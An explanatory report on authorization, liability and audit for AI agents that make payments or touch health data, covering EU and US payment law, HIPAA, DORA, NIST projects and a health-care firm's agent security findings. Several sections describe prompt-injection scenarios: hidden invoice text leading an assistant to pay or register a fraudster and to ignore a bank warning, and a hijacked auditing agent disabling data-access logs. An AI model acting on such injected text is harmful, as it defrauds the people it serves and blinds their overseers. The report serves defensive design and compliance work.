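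EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies in a card payment see what the consumer authorized. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange that information today, so a bank deciding a dispute may never see the limits the customer set.

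### EU rules on authentication and refunds

AP2 provides evidence for a dispute but doesn't determine who bears the loss. In the EU, the main rules on this are in the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) of 2015, which doesn't mention AI agents. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace much of PSD2, but it will apply only after a transition period.

PSD2 requires strong customer authentication when a payer starts an electronic payment. The payer must provide two of three kinds of evidence: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, the authentication must also apply to a specific amount and payee, a requirement known in AP2 and banking as dynamic linking.

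If Maria approves the exact purchase, AP2 fits this rule well. The trusted surface can show her the amount and payee, and changing either invalidates her signature. However, her bank or card issuer is responsible for authenticating her, so a fingerprint check in a shopping app counts only if the issuer has accepted it as its own authentication.

An overnight purchase by the assistant fits the authentication rules badly because Maria authenticated herself for a maximum amount and a choice of shops, and the assistant's signature shows only that it holds a key. The purchase might still qualify for an exemption, for example if it costs no more than 30 euros, Maria has added the shop to her bank's list of trusted payees, or the company uses a dedicated corporate payment process that regulators consider secure enough. Otherwise, the issuer can ask Maria to approve the final amount.

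The shop could also treat the purchase as a payment that it initiates under an earlier agreement, as with a subscription. Such payments generally need strong authentication only when the customer sets up the agreement. But here the customer's own agent decides when to buy and places the order, and PSD2 doesn't say whether that still counts as a payment initiated by the shop. This classification also affects refunds, because a consumer has eight weeks to reclaim a payment initiated by the shop if the agreement didn't state the exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably expect.

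Liability depends mainly on whether the customer consented. A bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. If the customer denies authorizing a payment, the bank must prove it was properly authenticated, and a record that somebody used the card or login isn't necessarily enough. If the bank didn't require strong authentication, the customer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently. The customer generally gets no such refund for a payment they authorized, even if a fraudster deceived them.

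If the assistant spends 600 euros under a mandate for 400 and the bank overlooks the limit, the customer has a strong argument that the payment was unauthorized. If hidden text leads the assistant to buy a worthless product for 390 euros, the bank can point to a signed mandate that covers the purchase. Maria's company has less protection than a consumer, because a business and its bank may agree to set aside the rules on proof and sharing losses.

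Since October 2025, another EU rule has required banks in the euro area to compare the payee's name with the account number before a customer authorizes a transfer in euros. In the case of the fraudulent invoice, the fraudster's account probably wouldn't match the supplier's name, and the bank would return a warning. If only the assistant receives that warning, the text that caused the payment could also contain an instruction to ignore it. The company's software should therefore stop the payment whenever such a warning arrives.

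### United States law on a payer who delegates

US federal law has no general equivalent of the EU's authentication rule. For consumer bank accounts, Regulation E limits a customer's loss from a lost or stolen card or login to $50 if they report it within two business days, and usually to $500 after that. But if a customer gives someone access to the account and that person spends more than agreed, the customer is fully liable until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's payments.

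The official commentary gives a family member or a co-worker as an example. If a court treated an agent or its vendor the same way, a consumer who connected an assistant to a bank account would pay for its mistakes. The rule defines a person as a human being or an organization, so software alone doesn't fit, and it's unclear from the text whether the vendor would. For credit cards, the $50 loss limit doesn't apply if the card's user had apparent authority, the doctrine South and colleagues discuss.

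Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted, governs transfers from business accounts. If a company and its bank agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the company generally bears the loss even from an unauthorized order. The assistant's order for 420 dollars would pass such a procedure because it comes from the right system with a valid credential. The recipient's bank may rely on the account number alone, unless it knows that the name and number belong to different parties.

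However, the bank must follow any written restrictions it has agreed with the company. If the agreement says agents may order payments only to listed suppliers, and the bank accepts an agent's order to pay someone else, it can't rely on the security procedure to pass the loss to the company.

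## What health, finance and EU rules require and the designs leave unmet

Payment law mostly settles who bears a loss, but hospitals and financial firms must also control access and keep records before anything goes wrong. Few have published what happens when they run agents under those rules. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a health-care technology company whose subsidiaries serve large hospital networks. It is one insider's account, written by an executive at the health-care company Commure, and it reports no outside audit.

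### Twelve keys in one agent's settings

The agents ran on OpenClaw, the program that Shapira and colleagues had tested, with Claude as the model. On 11 March 2026 an auditing agent named Tony searched their machines and found four problems that Maiti rates as high severity:

- One agent's shell settings contained 12 credentials, including a GitHub token and keys for Amazon's Bedrock model service. Every command started from that shell inherits them.
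- On the same machine, any process could read the file that held the agent's stored credentials.
- A second machine had the same fault.
- A third machine had a Bedrock key in its shell settings.

Tony removed the keys from the settings and tightened the file permissions the same day. But Maiti mentions saving backups of the edited files, which would still contain the keys, and doesn't mention replacing any keys. Unless the keys were replaced, anyone who had already copied one could keep using it. Four medium-severity findings, all about credentials in workspace files, were still open.

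The planned remedy is a proxy, a helper program that runs beside each agent and holds its keys. The agent sends each request to the proxy, which adds the key, forwards the request to the service and returns the answer. Because the agent never has the key, it can't reveal it if hijacked, but it can still use the key through the proxy. The proxy limits the number, size and destinations of requests, but none of these limits would stop an ordinary-looking request to delete a software project.

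Two more layers work outside the model. A sandbox called gVisor intercepts the agent's requests to the operating system, which adds 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for a reply from the model. Network rules let each agent reach only listed services. Research agents, for example, may reach Anthropic, GitHub and a project management tool. An attacker could still make such an agent post stolen data to the attacker's own GitHub page, because the rules don't restrict which GitHub accounts the agent can post to.

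In the last layer, OpenClaw labels each message with the sender's identity, the channel and the time, and marks quoted text, display names and tool output as untrusted. Maiti calls this envelope "cryptographically structured" but describes no signature that software checks. The model's instructions are to trust only the envelope, so it still has to distinguish real labels from imitations. Maiti acknowledges that this layer is the most brittle of the four.

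### How much the health-care report establishes

Maiti's report claims to cover all eleven attack patterns from *Agents of Chaos* in its abstract and nine in its conclusion, but its table matching attacks to defences supports only eight. Of the other three cases, one has only a partial defence, one is outside the scope, and one is helpful behaviour that needs no defence. Maiti also didn't rerun the attacks, so even the claims about those eight are arguments about what should happen. For instance, the network rules meant to address the disclosure of 124 email records wouldn't stop an agent from giving the records to someone in a chat channel it is allowed to use.

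It is also unclear how much of the architecture was running. The abstract describes it as deployed, but a later section calls it the "current migration target". None of the three machine images that Maiti describes included the proxy, and even the newest kept credentials in files. The images date from 3 February to 9 March 2026, a span of 34 days, although Maiti claims a 90-day record. The four findings are more convincing than the claims about the defences because Maiti identifies the machine, file and fault for each finding.

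### What HIPAA covers

HIPAA is the main US law on health privacy. Its Security Rule applies to electronic health information held by providers, insurers and the contractors that handle it for them. Three of the rule's technical standards bear directly on agents:

| Standard | What it requires | Evidence from the nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Give access only to persons or software programs that have been granted it, and give each user a unique identifier | Any process on two machines could read stored credentials. The proxy would hide the keys but not limit which operations they permit |
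| Authentication | Verify that a person or entity seeking access is the one claimed | The sender labels help, but a model interprets them |
| Audit controls | Record and examine activity in systems that contain or use the information | The company logged network traffic and administrative actions. Maiti describes no log that links a patient's record to an agent and a person |

Maiti's mapping leaves out the authentication standard, even though that standard most closely matches the attack in which a stranger posed as the agent's owner.

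An exposed key isn't automatically a HIPAA violation. The report doesn't establish that any of the 12 keys opened a system with patient data, or that anyone misused one. If someone had misused a key, the company would have had to find out whether the intruder reached patient data, which is hard without good logs. HIPAA gives a company at most 60 days after discovering a breach to tell patients.

### Which EU and banking rules apply now

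The EU AI Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, providers of AI systems that deal directly with people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. If Maria's assistant writes to a supplier's staff, this rule requires that they know it is an AI system, but not whose authority it has.

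The Act's duties on logs and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. These include many medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but probably not an assistant that pays invoices. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

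DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. An AI agent in a bank's systems falls under the same rules as other software. DORA covers Maria's bank but not her company.

The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), which supervises banks and insurers licensed in the state, covers the same subjects in a binding cybersecurity regulation. Its 2024 letter on AI risks is guidance and adds no new duties.

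| Subject | HIPAA Security Rule | AI Act, high-risk systems | DORA and its technical standards | NYDFS regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Unique identifier for each user | No general rule on identifying users | Users identifiable for their actions at all times; few shared accounts | Multi-factor authentication for individuals |
| Logs | Record and examine activity | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | Logs protected against tampering; the firm sets how long to keep them | Records to reconstruct material transactions, kept for five years; security audit trails, kept for three |
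| Human oversight | No specific rule for automated decisions | Competent people who can understand, override and stop the system | Management is responsible for technology risk | Senior leadership oversees cybersecurity risk |
| Separation of duties | No general rule | Two-person check for some biometric identification | No combination of access rights that could get around controls | Limits on privileged accounts |
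| Access review | Review and change access; end it when employment ends | No specific rule | At least yearly, or every six months for critical or important functions | At least yearly |
| Suppliers | Contracts with firms that handle health data | Written agreements between a system's provider and its suppliers | Required contract terms and a register of contracts | Due diligence and contract protections |

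HIPAA labels some measures "addressable", including those on reviewing and ending access. An organisation must adopt an addressable measure if it is reasonable and appropriate. If it is not, the organisation must document why and adopt an equivalent measure where that is reasonable.

### Showing who acted, and for whom

With Token Exchange, the bank's log would identify both Maria and her assistant. If the assistant used Maria's own login, the log would identify a user, as the rules require, but not the assistant. If several agents shared a key, the log might not identify any particular person.

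None of these rules clearly requires an agent to have its own identity, which is so far a matter of good practice. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

The designs don't identify who made a request when one agent serves many people. SAGA can trace a message to a billing agent and its owner, but not to the colleague who asked for it. If a hospital used one agent to look up records for a whole ward, a log that named only the agent or the head of the ward wouldn't help an investigator find out why someone opened a particular patient's file. The hospital's own software would have to authenticate the nurse and pass the nurse's identity along with each request.

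### Logs that show why a call happened

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by seven pieces of information. Together they make a good template for an audit record, shown here for the fraudulent invoice:

| Part of the record | The payment to the fraudster | A design that can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of principals | Maria, her assistant, the payment agent | Token Exchange |
| Operation | Make a payment | Progent |
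| Target | The bank's payment service | An audience-restricted token |
| Arguments | 420 euros to account LT-9009 | Progent |
| Delegated scope | September's invoices under 500 euros | A macaroon |
| Time and session | The hour and the task during which the call happened | AGENTCAP |
| Source of the content | The account number came from the invoice | CaMeL |

The last row would help an investigator most, because the other six describe a payment that looks normal. None of the four sets of rules explicitly requires a company to record it, so a company could keep a lawful log and still be unable to tell whether an assistant was deceived or a clerk was dishonest.

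The record also has to be reliable. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. Actions are easier to log reliably because an enforcement point can record each call without relying on the model. An agent's statement of its intent is weak evidence, as with the intents declared in AGENTCAP.

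One common way to make a log tamper-evident is to link its entries. If $e_i$ is the new entry, the software computes

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ joins the two values. Changing an old entry changes every later hash, so anyone who kept a recent hash can detect the change. The company could regularly send the latest hash to its auditor, because otherwise an employee who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recompute the rest. The chain doesn't reveal events that nobody logged in the first place.

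Maiti writes that Tony, an auditing agent, can't modify or delete the log of its own administrative actions, but it can change the settings for audit logs. Google's cloud service, which the company uses, always records administrative changes, but customers can choose whether it records who read data. A hijacked Tony might therefore turn off the record of who read data, which investigators need, and leave only a log entry showing that it changed the setting.

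### Records that hold across organisations

If Maria's assistant passes work to another company's payment agent, the evidence is split among at least her company, the payment agent's operator and the bank. Each may use different identifiers and keep its records for a different time. A bank under the New York regulation must keep its transaction records for five years, but an operator that keeps logs for only six months might have deleted them by the time the bank has to explain the payment.

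Some designs solve part of the problem. In VERA, both sides sign each delegation, so either can later prove it took place. AP2's signed receipts do the same for purchases. A Token Exchange token can carry the whole chain of agents, but an auditor would have to trust the authorization servers that assembled the chain. No design described so far gives every participant a common record of what the agents read and did. A complete common record would also disclose a great deal, and a hospital, for example, can't send a bank a patient's history to explain an invoice.

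A more modest arrangement would give each task a new random identifier that all the companies log, since reusing one would let them track the user. Each company would keep its own records and agree by contract to retain them for a set time and produce them in an investigation. Their clocks would also have to match, and DORA's technical standards already require financial firms to synchronise theirs to a reliable source.

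### Proof that a person understood the grant

The AI Act will require the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must let them understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, and stop the system. These duties don't require proof that the overseer understood each approval.

The designs are good at proving that somebody approved something. AP2 shows the user the exact purchase on a screen that no model controls, and Progent can ask for approval before it widens a policy. The user's signature or click records the approval, but Maria could approve the fraudster's account without checking it against anything.

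NIST compares prompt fatigue to an attack on login systems in which attackers who know a password send its owner repeated login requests until the owner approves one to make them stop. Approvals given out of fatigue lose their value as evidence of accountability. NIST also warns about MCP's elicitation feature, which asks the user for more information during a task. This is useful for clarifying a request, but it could also prompt the user to enter a password, which would let the agent impersonate them.

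To get better evidence of oversight than a click, a company could occasionally insert test requests that a careful reviewer should refuse, such as a payment to an account that doesn't match the supplier's name, and record how many the reviewer approves. The test payments would have to be harmless if approved. If Maria approves nine out of ten of them, her signature on real requests is weak evidence of oversight, and the company should show her fewer requests or move the check into software. No law discussed here requires such tests, and none of the designs includes them.

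### Limits on what permitted actions add up to

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources, chosen from about 180, and concluded that the main unresolved gaps are runtime enforcement and limits on combined actions. They argue that every consequential action should be traceable to the person who authorized it, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. Few documented deployments meet all three conditions reliably from start to finish. Because this is a narrative review, its conclusion rests on their judgement of the literature, not on a measurement of how many systems fail.

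Runtime enforcement means deciding whether to allow each tool call when the agent makes it, based on the call's actual arguments. Progent and AGENTCAP do this in benchmarks that simulate offices and banks, so methods for checking calls exist despite the review's finding. A real hospital or bank would also need to know how often the checks stop urgent work, who may override them, and whether an agent can reach the same system by another route.

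DORA's technical standards require banks to avoid combinations of access rights that could be used to get around controls. Suppose one bank clerk may add suppliers to the register and a colleague has to approve payments. If they share an assistant that holds both sets of rights, a fraudster could hide text in an invoice that leads it to register him as a supplier and then pay him. Each call would be within one employee's authority. *Bounded Agents* could forbid the pair of actions, but only within one session. A bank could instead give the two employees' agents separate credentials and have the payment system reject any order from the agent that registered the payee.

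A second agent isn't automatically an independent check. If the agent that approves payments reads the same invoice and uses the same model as the one that orders them, text hidden in the invoice may deceive both. Tony now both finds and fixes faults, and Maiti proposes separating those duties as well, so that one system scans and another, with its own authorization, makes changes.

Combining data can also cause harm. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result. Suppose a hospital's receptionist is allowed to see patients' appointment times and, on a separate list, which room each clinic uses. An agent that joins the two could reveal that a certain patient is seeing a cancer specialist. The labels in CaMeL and Fides wouldn't prevent this, because anyone who may read both parts may also read the combined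 value. The hospital would have to anticipate that combination and write a separate rule for it.

### Access reviews and revocation

A yearly access review suits employees, who may keep the same access for years, but an agent may exist for only five minutes. By the time of the review, its tokens will have expired and it won't be on the list of current accounts. The review should therefore also cover the policies for issuing tokens, who may start agents, and the broadest authority each policy can grant.

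Maiti's findings show why long-lived keys need an ordinary review. Tony's scan is good evidence that someone looked for misplaced keys, but it doesn't show whether the agents still needed the access those keys gave. MiniScope and Progent can help answer that, because they produce an explicit list of permissions that a reviewer can compare with the agent's task.

The rules on removing access don't set a time in minutes. DORA's standards require removal "without undue delay", and the New York regulation requires firms to end access promptly when someone leaves. An hour's delay might be acceptable for a departing employee, but a revoked agent that makes 60 requests a minute could complete 720 in the twelve minutes allowed by the earlier example's ten-minute approval and two-minute delay.

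Companies that responded to a separate NIST request for information, including Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare, called for unique agent identities and revocation "at machine speed", in the words of Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The arithmetic supports that answer, though Okta has an interest in it because it sells identity systems.

On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines tell US agencies and cloud providers how to issue, verify and revoke tokens for logins and for access by software. For a private company, following them is good practice but not a legal duty.

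VERA identifies which agents should lose their authority, and Dantuluri and Sundi's broker can immediately refuse a revoked token for the tools behind the broker. But the designs still lack a dependable way to notify every service that might accept the token, including services at other companies. The company also needs evidence that each service received the notice, such as a signed confirmation stating when it stopped accepting the token.

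### Suppliers that an agent finds by itself

The rules on suppliers are written for companies that choose their suppliers before using them. An agent can discover a new tool during a task and send it data a second later. Before a hospital's agent sends a patient's record to an outside transcription tool, HIPAA requires the hospital to have a contract with the tool's operator, because the operator will be handling health data for the hospital. A bank has a similar problem under DORA, since it must keep a register of its technology contracts and remains responsible for what its suppliers do.

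A signed A2A card can show who published an agent, and OAuth can show that a server accepts the right tokens, but neither shows that a contract exists. The simplest remedy is an enforcement point that lets agents reach only contracted services, much like the network rules in Maiti's design. It should also check what data each contract covers, because a supplier approved for calendars shouldn't receive medical records. The supplier may still pass the work to a subcontractor's agent, which the hospital's enforcement point can't detect. The contract has to cover that case, and the supplier's logs have to show whether the supplier complied.

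### NIST's agent identity project

Booth and colleagues also raise most of these questions in a concept paper that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published in February 2026. The centre builds working examples from commercial products and publishes guides to them. The paper proposes such a project for agents inside companies, with office work, security and software development as possible uses. The project would draw on MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE, SCIM (a standard for creating and removing accounts across systems) and NGAC (a standard for detailed access policies).

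The first phase would exclude external agents from untrusted sources. That makes the project easier to complete, since a company can control its own agents, but it also leaves out the hardest case of keeping records across organisations.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's description of a conference session on the project, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST followed up with two blog posts. The August post, *Back to the Future*, covered poor practices to avoid. Its planned sequel on the principles of durable design, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October.

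In mid-November, the web page for NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* project still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's new term for what the concept paper called AI.) NCCoE has released a summary of the responses and now accepts comments continuously. But the page still describes the project as potential and a draft project description as a future step, so companies don't yet have a finished NIST guide for agents to follow.

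### Whether existing identity standards are enough

Many security engineers think the standards are adequate but companies don't use them properly, and much of the evidence supports this view. All four of Maiti's serious findings were mistakes in storing keys that could have happened with any software. Many of the MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues found had no login, and a new protocol will not help companies that leave authentication switched off.

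NIST describes shared passwords, long-lived keys and overly broad access as decades-old problems in identity systems, and points out that companies can already issue short-lived, narrow tokens for a single service. OAuth extensions can also tie those tokens to a key and express detailed permissions. But NIST also writes that the standards will need to evolve, and that consumer agents are a harder case because a company has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer.

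*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) calls OAuth, OpenID Connect and similar protocols "fundamentally inadequate" for large systems of short-lived, interdependent agents and proposes a replacement. CoSAI, an industry coalition, makes a milder point in *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), which says that companies built their identity systems for people and for machines that rarely change.

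The OpenID Foundation (2026) describes the gap as one between the detailed answers that agents and their users expect from identity systems and what companies have put in place. Its earlier white paper, edited by South (2025), likewise lists both resources that developers can use today and basic problems that remain open. This seems the most accurate description, because problems that existing resources can solve need different work from unsolved ones. With existing standards, a company can give each agent its own identity, shorten the life of its tokens and restrict them to one service. Those steps would have prevented or limited much of the damage that Maiti's exposed keys could have caused.

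The designs wouldn't stop the payment to the fraudster. As a reader commented under NIST's post, an agent can drift from what the user intended even when every identity is known and every authorization is valid. OAuth's detailed permissions could carry the rule "registered suppliers only" to a bank that supports them, but someone would still have to write the rule.
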